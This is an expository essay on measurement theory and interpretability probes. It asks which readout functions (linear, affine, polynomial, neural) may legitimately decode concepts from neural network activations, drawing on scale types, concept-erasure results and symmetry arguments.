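# Which Functions May Read Concepts from a Neural Network's Activations? Measurement Theory and Admissible Readouts

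## Scales, activations and readouts

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations. The numbers these calculations produce are the network's activations, and anyone with access to the network can record them. Interpretability is the study of what information activations carry and how the network uses them. One of its most common methods is to fit a function from activations to the value of a concept, such as the sentiment of a film review, the truth of a statement or the year in which a person was born. If the function predicts the concept well on new inputs, researchers often conclude that the network represents the concept. The strength of that conclusion depends on which functions they were willing to try. Most researchers treat a weighted sum of activations that recovers birth years as evidence about the network, but they are more suspicious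 when a large second network recovers them, because the second network may have computed the years itself.

Measurement theory uses mathematics and philosophy to examine what numbers can express when people assign them to things, and it has roots in the late nineteenth century. A 12-inch rod is also 30.48 centimetres long, and only some conclusions about rods hold regardless of the unit. Few published works connect this theory with interpretability, although researchers in both fields must decide which functions to allow. Both fields also use the words "linear", "transformation" and "admissible", but with different meanings.

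### Scales and what they leave open

Hand's *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (1996) introduces the theory with a set of rigid rods. When two rods lie side by side with their left ends aligned, rod x is not shorter than rod y if its right end reaches at least as far. We then assign each rod a number M so that M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is not shorter than y. For three rods of increasing length, both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 meet this condition. A second relation holds when two rods placed end to end match a third. If the numbers must also reflect this relation, so that the number for the joined pair is the sum of the two separate numbers, most of the earlier assignments fail. Those that remain differ only in their unit, as inches differ from centimetres. Each further relation that the numbers must preserve shrinks the set of possible assignments.

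The representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* ranks as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date, defines a scale as a structure-preserving map (a homomorphism) from things and their relations to numbers and their relations. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) distinguish two problems. The representation problem is to prove that such a map exists for a given set of things and relations. The uniqueness problem is to find all the others. If f is one scale, then every other scale for the same attribute has the form φ∘f (apply f, then recode the result with φ), where φ belongs to a definite family of functions called the admissible transformations. A uniqueness theorem, as Narens and Luce (1986) use the term, describes this family completely. By the theorem for length, any two scales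 differ by a positive factor, and multiplying any scale by a positive factor gives another scale.

*Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) uses a preference ranking to show that some features of numbers can come from the procedure used to assign them. Suppose a person ranks three items by preference. The first item gets the number 1. The second gets 1 + ½ if the person prefers it to the first, and ½ otherwise. If the third falls between the two, it gets their average. If the person prefers the second item to the third and the third to the first, the second, third and first items get 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The order of these numbers matches the person's preferences, but the equal gaps come from the procedure. Any strictly increasing recoding would record the ranking just as well.

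The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard classification of scales. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members ended as divided as they began. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before. The table lists his four types. The claims in the last two columns serve as a test because they mention no unit.

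| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | A meaningful claim | A meaningless claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | county codes on car number plates | These two cars come from the same county. | This car's county is higher than that one's. |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | Quartz is harder than calcite. | Calcite exceeds gypsum in hardness by as much as gypsum exceeds talc. |
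| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | It warmed more on Tuesday than on Wednesday. | Tuesday was twice as hot as Monday. |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | height | Ada is twice as tall as Boris. | Ada is three taller than Boris. |

Each set of transformations in the table contains the one below it. More claims survive a smaller set of transformations, so a ratio scale supports every claim an interval scale does and more. Counting gives a type not in the table, which Suppes and Zinnes call an absolute scale, where the only admissible transformation leaves every number unchanged. They note that infinitely many further types are possible, most of them of no empirical interest. Stevens also listed the statistics permissible for each type, a rule that statisticians still dispute.

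The word "linear" can mean different things in measurement theory and machine learning. Stevens assigns interval scales to the "general linear group", and Hand and Narens (1981) also call the transformations of these scales linear. These transformations, often written y = a + bx, include a constant. In machine learning and most of mathematics, a function with a constant is affine, and a strictly linear function has none. Usage in machine learning is also loose. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) call a map with a constant term linear because the constant drops out once they subtract the average from the data. The inputs differ too, because Stevens's x is a single number already on a scale, whereas a readout takes a list of thousands of numbers.

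### Meaningful claims and valid inferences

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. In their example, yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, so today's is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, and the choice between the two scales is arbitrary.

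Ratios of temperature differences are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppose the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The rises are 19 and 20 degrees, and their ratio is 0.95. In Celsius the rises are about 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and their ratio is again 0.95. When x is converted to ax + b, subtracting one value from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a. Suppes and Zinnes stress that meaningfulness is a property of a whole statement, never of an operation alone. Computing a mean involves adding temperatures, but "January's mean maximum exceeded February's" is meaningful because it is true on every temperature scale or on none. "Monday's and Tuesday's maxima together exceed Wednesday's" also adds temperatures, but it is not meaningful because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius.

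Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, derives a rule of inference from this definition. Scientists calculate with scale-specific claims, which refer to numbers on a particular scale ("Ada's height in inches is more than twice Boris's"), but they usually want scale-free claims, which don't ("Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris"). The inference from a result on scale M to the corresponding scale-free claim is valid if the scale-free claim is meaningful and M is a permissible scale for the attribute. This is because, for any permissible scale, a meaningful claim is true exactly when its counterpart on that scale is true.

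If someone measures the temperature on the three days in Fahrenheit, they find that the first rise was 0.95 of the second. This scale-free claim is meaningful because temperature here is an interval attribute, and Fahrenheit is a permissible scale for it, so the conclusion follows. The rule's first condition would fail if the result were "110 is 1.10 times 100". The second would fail if the thermometer's dial showed the square of the Fahrenheit reading. On the three days it would show 3,600, 6,241 and 9,801. The days would still be in the right order, and the claim about rises would still be meaningful. But the rises on the dial would be 2,641 and 3,560, and their ratio of 0.74 would be worthless as a statement about temperature.

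In practice the second condition is often harder to establish. Mayo-Wilson retells an argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus about memory experiments. Two groups try to recall letters after 5 seconds and again after 20, and one group's recall rate falls more steeply. If recall rate is a linear function of memory strength (in Stevens's sense, which allows an added constant), it follows that this group's memories fade faster. But the recall data alone don't show that the function is linear, and if it is curved, the other group's memories may be the ones that fade faster. Mayo-Wilson does not discuss neural networks, but a researcher who wants to infer what a network represents from a readout's numbers faces much the same problem.

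The rule gives a sufficient condition for a scale-free conclusion, but not a necessary one. In Mayo-Wilson's example, two teams run a race and the officials record only the finishing places. Places are not a permissible scale for time, but if every runner on one team finished ahead of every runner on the other, the first team's average time was faster.

### Activations and readouts

For a given input, each layer of a network computes a vector of d numbers called the activation, written h. A language model computes one such vector per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher has to choose which layer and token to read from. A readout is a function f that maps h to a value of a concept, and the readout class is the set of functions from which the researcher may choose f. A readout fitted to examples is a trained readout, usually called a probe.

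Fitting a probe is ordinary supervised learning, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it. In the procedure that *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives for models that control robots, researchers feed each observation to the model, save the activation at every layer, and pair it with the value of the target feature at that moment. They then choose the weights w and constant b that fit the training data. The probed network stays frozen.

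*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a probe on 100 prompts that put values in conflict, 42 of which led to a response that judges labelled as derailing. The probe predicts this label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The activation holds 8,192 numbers. With 8,192 weights and only 100 examples, a probe can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random. The researchers therefore split the data into five parts and scored the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They chose the penalty on large weights by a second round of splitting inside the training data. They also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure how well the probe scores by chance.

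A probe's accuracy depends on the labels as much as on the function. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

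Three scores are in common use. Accuracy is the share of new examples that the readout classifies correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a truth probe that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to classify unambiguous statements as true or false with 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the task is to identify a model's hidden concept from six candidates, so guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, while the probes are right more than 98 per cent of the time. In the study with 42 derailing prompts and 58 others, always answering "other" would be right 58 per cent of the time. That study therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, for which chance is 50 per cent.

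For a quantity such as a birth year the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − f(hᵢ))² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the true value for example i and z̄ is the average. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no concepts when the readout returns a graded score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, counting ties as half.

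Stevens's table classifies statistics by which recodings leave them unchanged. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing recoding leaves it unchanged. R² stays the same if one recodes both the true values and the predictions by the same ax + b, but a logarithm or a square will change it. As *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) puts it, a raw probe score has "no intrinsic scale of evidential strength". Decodability, the accuracy with which some readout in a given class predicts a concept on new inputs, is always relative to that class.

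The main classes are these. The last column counts the coefficients that a readout with one output needs for an activation of 8,192 numbers.

| Readout class | Formula | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | f(h) = w·h | 8,192 |
| Affine | f(h) = w·h + b | 8,193 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | f(h) = c + Σ cᵢhᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ, with i ≤ j | 33,566,721 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 100 units | f(h) = v·σ(Wh + b) + c | 819,401 |

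In the linear and affine formulas, w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its own weight. The polynomial also includes products of pairs of activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the number of terms for n inputs and degree ℓ as the binomial coefficient "n + ℓ choose ℓ", which grows so fast that unrestricted polynomials of high degree are impractical. In the neural network, W is a table of weights, b is now a vector of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the formula would be affine. With enough hidden units, the network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

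*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares probes of different designs. One needs no fitted weights and checks whether an activation points more towards the average of the positive examples or the average of the negative ones. Another, an attention probe, reads the activations at all token positions and learns two vectors. One vector determines how much each position counts, and the other reads a value from each position. Because the weights on the positions depend on the activations, the probe's output is not linear in the activations.

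Whether a readout can find a concept depends on both the class of readouts allowed and the score used to judge them. For example, say an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the concept is whether they agree, so that z = h₁h₂. A polynomial of degree 2 reads this concept perfectly. The best affine readout returns zero every time, so its R² is 0, and no affine readout has an AUROC above one half. Yet an affine rule with a threshold ("agree" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1) classifies three of the four combinations correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent.

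Researchers disagree about how to interpret a gap between probe classes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares logistic regression (an affine readout followed by a fixed curve that turns scores into probabilities) with two-layer networks, and treats a gap between them as a sign of distributed or nonlinear encoding. Lee and Kondor warn that a probe from a sufficiently expressive class may succeed because of its own power. Both interpretations fit the toy case, because the activation contains the information and the readout does the multiplication that extracts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe of any class shows only what one can decode from the activations, unless researchers also intervene on what it has found.

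### Three places where a transformation can act

The researcher's final number is φ(f(g(h))). The function g transforms the activations h, the readout f maps the result to a number, and φ recodes that number.

If someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation h and halves the next layer's weights on that coordinate, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. This is a reparameterisation, and it shows that the coordinates of h are partly arbitrary. Lee and Kondor point out that a readout f can follow such a change. If the new activation is h′ = g(h), then f′ = f∘g⁻¹ returns the same number for each input as before. For example, f(h) = 2h₁ − h₂ returns 5 when h = (3, 1). After the doubling, h′ is (6, 1), and the readout h₁′ − h₂′ again returns 5. If g instead adds 10 to the second coordinate, h′ is (3, 11) and the matching readout is 2h₁′ − h₂′ + 10. Because of the added constant,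 this readout belongs to an affine class but not to a strictly linear one. The small difference between the first two rows of the table can therefore decide whether a concept still counts as readable after a harmless shift. In an argument from symmetry, one starts with the changes g that make no difference to the network and works out which readout classes can follow all of them.

The probing debate is about whether f should be restricted to weighted sums or may also be a polynomial or a network of any size. In the toy case, this choice alone raised R² from 0 to 1 on the same activations.

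Measurement theory's admissible transformations apply at the third place, to the number a readout returns. If a readout returns birth years, subtracting 622 from all of them or converting them to months preserves everything that matters for an interval scale. Squaring them does not, because it changes how the gaps between years compare. In each case φ maps one number to another and does not take h as an input.

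Lee and Kondor also call probe families "admissible", but they apply the word to f. In measurement theory, it applies to transformations of the readout's results. The scale type limits these transformations, but not how complicated the function from h to the results may be. Birth year is an interval attribute, and interval scales admit only transformations of the form ax + b, but it doesn't follow that one should read birth years with an affine function. A deep, highly nonlinear network that returned everyone's correct year of birth would still be returning numbers on an interval scale. Conversely, an affine readout that scores statements for truth may return numbers in which only the order carries information, or in which even the order carries none.

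Composing functions gives another function, so it takes some care to decide which place a function belongs in. Logistic regression applies an S-shaped curve to w·h + b. The result is nonlinear in h, but the curve is strictly increasing, so on an ordinal view it merely recodes an affine readout. In the toy case, applying φ(s) = s²/2 − 1 to the affine score s = h₁ + h₂ gives +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ, which reads out the concept perfectly. But this φ sends both s = 2 and s = −2 to the same number, so it isn't one-to-one and is admissible for none of Stevens's four types. Applying it to the affine score therefore produces a new readout from a larger class rather than a recoding. The hidden layer of a neural-network readout transforms the activations before the final weighted sum, as g does, but it belongs to f because the researcher has trained it to suit the concept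 and nothing in the probed network compensates for it.

What type of scale, if any, are a readout's numbers on? Suppes and Zinnes insist that this cannot be determined from the numbers alone. One also has to say which things the numbers describe and which relations among those things they are meant to preserve. For birth years, the relations are who was born earlier and by how much, according to the calendar. A high R² shows that the readout's numbers track these relations well on the inputs tested. Hand distinguishes measurement meant to represent relations from measurement meant only to predict, and training a probe on labels seems to be prediction. Comparing the readout with the labels cannot by itself show whether the network's computation treats one person as older than another, or one gap between births as longer than another.

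## The case for linear and affine readouts

Most researchers who fit a probe choose a weighted sum, with or without a constant, mainly because networks consist largely of weighted sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how, in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the block that processes each token on its own begins by computing W₁h + b₁. Each hidden unit therefore computes an affine function of h before applying a nonlinear one. Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, also begin with weighted sums of h. At the end of the network, the output head scores each token in the vocabulary with a weighted sum of the final activation.

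If a weighted sum of the activations h tracks a concept, that concept is available to the next layer in one step. Suppose w·h tracks the sentiment of a film review. A single hidden unit in the next layer could have w as its weights, and sentiment would then affect everything that depends on that unit. If only a large second network can recover sentiment from h, the remaining layers would have to do comparable work before sentiment could affect the output, and they may not do it.

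A weighted sum also does little computation of its own. It can't multiply two coordinates or carry out a sequence of steps, so if it gives "not bad at all" a positive score, an earlier layer has probably processed the negation. This is a matter of degree, because even layers with random weights can make some concepts easier to read.

### From probes to a hypothesis

A layer computes its activation from the previous layer's, so it can't contain more information about a picture than the previous layer did. Yet deeper layers are more useful for recognising what the picture shows. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) explain that layers change the form of the information. They print a photograph of a lion next to the same image as a table of digits, and point out that only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to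 escape.

Alain and Bengio then fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe that predicts an image's category from the raw pixels is wrong on 99 per cent of new images. The error is 94 per cent after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31 per cent after the last, with only one slight rise along the way. Training directly pushes only the last layer to produce activations that a linear classifier can use, so Alain and Bengio regard the improvement in earlier layers as a by-product. Their probe computes Wh + b and converts the results to probabilities. Adding b makes it affine, although the paper's title calls it linear. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

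The linear representation hypothesis turns this kind of finding into a general claim. In the version that popularized the phrase in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Researchers had already noticed in 2013 that the vectors a network assigned to words satisfied approximate equations such as king − queen ≈ man − woman. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also show that the early evidence depended heavily on the test, since one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one benchmark but under 30 per cent on a larger one.

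The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, and it has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of those features. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. A feature is then linearly represented if some W and b give Wh + b an expected loss below a tolerance fixed in advance. This is a testable claim about an affine readout.

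"Linear representation" can refer to different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a displacement v, which is how activations move when a concept changes, from the weights w that read the concept. Both are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when activations are rescaled. If v and w are both (1, 1), then w·v = 2. When the first coordinate of every activation doubles, v becomes (2, 1), but w has to become (½, 1) to return the same readings. Finding good weights is therefore not the same as finding the direction in which the concept moves activations. The argument from the next layer's weighted sums concerns only w.

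### An argument from architecture

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, stated that the prevalence of linear layers in networks favours linear representations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turned this observation into a theorem about transformers. The theorem assumes that each layer adds its output to a running activation and that the same weights apply in every context. It also assumes that the output head, and the part of an attention head that determines what information it passes on, act on this activation as linear maps. The paper calls these maps linear interfaces.

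They then call a feature communicable if at least two contexts, such as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", share a value of it and a weighted sum of an interface's outputs recovers the feature's value in every context.

1. The interface's outputs are weighted sums of h, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The recovered value is therefore w·h for some fixed w.
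2. Two contexts with the same value have the same w·h, so the difference between their activations is perpendicular to w.
3. Each activation splits into a part that determines w·h and a part perpendicular to w, which has no effect on it.
4. The first parts, collected from all contexts, span a subspace that depends on the feature and the network's weights but not on any single context.

Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear probes work because of how transformers are built. But their argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which comes directly from defining a communicable feature as one that a weighted sum can read. The theorem therefore describes what follows once a concept is linearly readable, and gives no reason to expect that sentiment or truth will be.

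The definition also has a gap, because the weighted sum has to return g(value) but g may be any function, including a constant one. If all the weights are zero, w·h is 0 in every context, so every feature that occurs twice counts as communicable. One can close the gap by making g assign different numbers to different values, but then the definition requires an exact linear readout from the start. The split in the third step is also not unique. With w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), the relevant part could be (3, 0) or (3, 7), since both give w·h = 3. If one always takes the part parallel to w, the subspace is the line through w.

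The assumption of linear interfaces also needs qualifying. Most transformers normalise the activation before a layer or the output head uses it, which involves dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. Saurez and colleagues show that normalisation preserves a feature's direction, but divides its strength in each context by that context's standard deviation and adds a learned constant to the activation. They therefore claim only that the feature remains "affinely decodable". The division can reverse the order of a concept's strengths across contexts. If a concept has strength 4 in one context and 3 in another, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the strengths after normalisation are 2 and 3.

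Saurez and colleagues' experiment on the output head is more informative than their theorem. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers, and replaced its linear output head with a small nonlinear network. In some runs this head was right about 95 per cent of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20 per cent of the time. In other runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. So activations can hold information that a weighted sum largely misses, provided that the next stage can extract it. This supports their argument about the final layer, where an ordinary transformer has a linear head. It counts against extending the argument to earlier layers, because everything after a middle layer amounts to a nonlinear head. They acknowledge part of this problem. An attention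 head multiplies weighted sums of two activations together to determine which tokens to draw on, and their theorem doesn't cover features that work through such products.

As Lee and colleagues point out, other proofs that training favours linear structure also apply only to the final layer. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, which nobody has explained well. One broad study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

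The evidence that contexts share directions is therefore mostly empirical. Saurez and colleagues used a model's activations for the names of five countries, including "France", as directions for classifying descriptions that never name the country. With no training, the best attention head in Llama-3-8B classified 83 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The best head in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, classified 38 per cent correctly. Reporting only the best head inflates both figures, though hardly enough to explain 83 per cent.

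### Where the constant puts zero

The difference between linear and affine readouts starts to matter when someone wants to say that one review is twice as positive as another, or that a text contains no sentiment. The example here uses three reviews, A, B and C, with two-number activations and the weights w = (1, ½). The columns show readouts fitted to the same star ratings, written in three different ways.

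| Review | Activation | Ratings from 1 to 5: w·h | Ratings from 0 to 4: w·h − 1 | Ratings from −2 to 2: w·h − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All three readouts fit perfectly. In the first, C's reading is twice B's. In the second, it is three times B's, and A's reading is zero, as if A had none of the concept. In the third, B and C have opposite signs. But in every column, the gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B. If equal gaps in stars mark equal steps in sentiment, the readings support claims about gaps, as on any interval scale, but their zero point comes from the labels, through the constant b. In logistic regression, b also depends on how common the concept is in the training data. Changing that data from 50 to 90 per cent positive reviews typically raises b by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9),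 even though the sentiment of the individual reviews hasn't changed.

Leaving out the constant makes zero depend on the origin of activation space, which may be arbitrary, so it doesn't produce a natural zero. If the next layer computes W₁h + b₁, adding (2, 2) to every activation and subtracting W₁(2, 2) from b₁ leaves that layer's output unchanged. But the readings w·h become 4, 5 and 7, so C now has 1.4 times B's score.

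Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, see no justification for treating the origin as the point where a concept is absent, since typical activations are often far from it and the typical level of most behaviours is not zero. They measure from a chosen reference activation instead. The usual evidence for directions can't show whether the origin marks a concept's absence, because subtracting one word vector from another cancels any constant. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows formally that if changing a concept always shifts the activation by a fixed amount, the map from concepts to activations must be affine but need not be linear.

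The simplest concepts to handle are those that already have a natural zero. The number of black stones on a board is a count, so if an affine readout returns the right counts, we can use it to claim that one board has twice as many black stones as another, whatever the readout's constant term. For sentiment, we would first have to define its absence. If that means text without any evaluation, then weather reports, recipes and bus timetables should all get the same reading, and that reading could serve as zero. If their readings differ, sentiment has no single zero.

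The network can also supply a zero. Many hidden units output w·h + b₁ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If we shift the activations and adjust b₁ to compensate, such a unit still outputs 0 for the same inputs. We can also multiply w and b₁ by a positive number and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's behaviour. This rescales the unit's output but keeps its zero fixed, so the output is on what Stevens calls a ratio scale. But that scale measures how strongly the unit drives the next layer, which may or may not correspond to an amount of sentiment.

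### When every affine readout fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that for a concept with two or more classes, such as true and false, no affine readout beats the best constant guess on any convex loss exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises.

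One half of the proof replaces each prediction with the average prediction for its class, which never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex. For an affine readout, a class's average prediction is the prediction at its average activation. If all classes share the same average activation, every input now gets the same prediction, so the original readout was no better than a constant. The other half supposes that two class means differ. Adding a small linear term to the best constant readout can then raise a class's score more, on average, for inputs in that class than for other inputs, which lowers the cross-entropy. The corresponding result for squared error is that an affine readout of a number such as a birth year can achieve an R² above 0 if and only if at least one coordinate of the activation has nonzero covariance with the year.

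The theorem covers losses, and its conclusion can fail for other scores. Suppose an activation is a single number that is always 0 for true statements, while for false ones it is −1 two times out of three and +2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so no affine readout has a lower loss than a constant guess. Yet the number itself ranks a random true statement above a random false one two times out of three, an AUROC of 0.67. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that logistic regression fitted to such data would return a constant, with an AUROC of 0.5. A researcher who reports this score has shown that the fitted readout is useless, but other affine readouts may still rank more than half of the pairs correctly.

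*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out that a classifier can also have perfect accuracy despite a poor loss. A classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 never makes a mistake, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss.

In practice nobody observes the true means. Two finite samples almost never have identical averages, so some affine readout will beat a constant on the training data by chance. A probe fitted to too few examples may also miss a real difference. A negative result on new data is evidence that the means are close, but it doesn't prove that they are equal.

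Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to remove concepts. Their method, LEACE, makes the class means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible. They applied it to parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is some of the best support for affine readouts, since the network's performance evidently depended on the kind of information they can read. The size of the effect is less certain, because part of the damage can come from the editing itself. An older method that also equalises the means but disturbs the activations more raised the error to 3.24.

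### The exclusive-or

Activations can have the same mean for every value of a concept and still carry complete information about it. This happens in the earlier toy case, where the concept z is whether two ±1 coordinates, x₁ and x₂, agree. This concept is a form of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The table lists the four equally likely combinations.

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept z | Affine readout | Product x₁x₂ |
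|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | b + w₁ + w₂ | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | b − w₁ − w₂ | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | b + w₁ − w₂ | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | b − w₁ + w₂ | −1 |

The mean activation is (0, 0) in both classes, so by the theorem every affine readout fails. We can also see this from the readout's average squared error, which is 1 + b² + w₁² + w₂² because the cross terms cancel. Any nonzero weight increases this error. Adding a threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. The two scores for "agree" add up to 2b, as do the two scores for "differ", so the "agree" scores can't both be higher than both "differ" scores.

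The next layer can easily compute this concept. One hidden unit can compute x₁ + x₂ and another −x₁ − x₂, with each returning 0 when its sum is negative. Their outputs add up to 2 when the coordinates agree and to 0 when they differ. Both units start with a weighted sum, as the argument for affine readouts requires, but neither sum reads the concept. The next layer can therefore use concepts that no affine readout finds, in addition to those that an affine readout does find.

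The failure also depends on the mix of inputs. If both coordinates are +1 in 40 per cent of cases and the other combinations have 20 per cent each, the class means separate and the best affine readout reaches an R² of about 0.05. Among inputs where x₁ = +1, the concept is x₂, which a weighted sum reads perfectly. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found something similar when they used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from an image model's activations. Their attempts to recover this information across all patients did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

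Something like an exclusive-or also arises in the Othello network, where probes separated "mine" from "yours" much better than black from white. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, so its colour is the product of two ±1 variables, ownership and turn. A researcher who probed only for colour might have wrongly concluded that no affine readout could recover the board.

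*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies networks that learn about objects with two properties, shape and colour. It compares the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. If the two are parallel, a shape probe trained on red objects will tend to work on blue ones too. An exclusive-or component in the activations, which depends on the combination of shape and colour, makes the two directions differ. When the shape component has length 2 and the exclusive-or component has length 1, at right angles to it, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

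In their simplified linear model, the cosine approaches 1 with enough training if the labels give shape and colour separately. In a deep image network they trained, it levelled off well below 1. They also proved that two common nonlinear functions make the directions less parallel in their model of very wide networks, and they found signs of the same effect in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model. Removing the nonlinearity made linear probes carry over better to new conditions. An affine readout may therefore work better on the weighted sums inside a layer than on the activations the layer computes from them.

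## The case for letting the representation's symmetries choose

The argument for affine readouts starts from what the next layer can do in one step, whereas Lee and Kondor start from the fact that the coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. Suppose two language models give identical outputs on every input. Any property that a good probe reads from one should then have a counterpart in the other, but the two models may write their activations in very different coordinates. If a readout class contains a suitable function for only one of the models, a researcher will conclude that only that model represents the concept, based on a difference in coordinates that has no effect on behaviour. Lee and Kondor therefore ask which readout classes still contain a suitable function after any change of coordinates that leaves the outputs identical.

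### What identical outputs leave open

The output head scores each token as λ·h, where h is the final activation, a list of d numbers, and λ is the token's own list of d weights. Suppose two models, whose final activations h and h* both have d numbers, give every token the same score on every input. To rule out unused dimensions, suppose also that the first model's activations span all d dimensions (no weighted sum of the coordinates is zero on every input unless all its weights are zero), and that each model's token weights do too. Lee and Kondor prove that exactly one invertible matrix G then satisfies h* = Gh for every input.

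The proof amounts to solving simultaneous equations. Let L be a square matrix whose rows are the first model's weights for d tokens, chosen so that the rows are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Let L* hold the second model's weights for the same tokens. Because the two models give equal scores, L*h* = Lh. If the rows of L* were dependent, some fixed combination of the d scores would be zero on every input. Since the first model's activations span every dimension, the rows of L would then be dependent too, which they are not. So L* is invertible, and h* = L*⁻¹Lh.

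Suppose two models each have two tokens and activations with two coordinates. The first model's token weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the first model, the activation (3, 1) gives scores of 3 and 1. To give the same scores, the second model's activation must be (2, 1), because 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1.

Language models turn scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This makes the token weights less constrained, but under slightly stronger assumptions the activations still differ only by an invertible linear map. Many classifiers also add a constant to each score. Adjusting these constants can compensate for shifting all the activations by a fixed vector c, so the relation becomes affine: h* = Gh + c.

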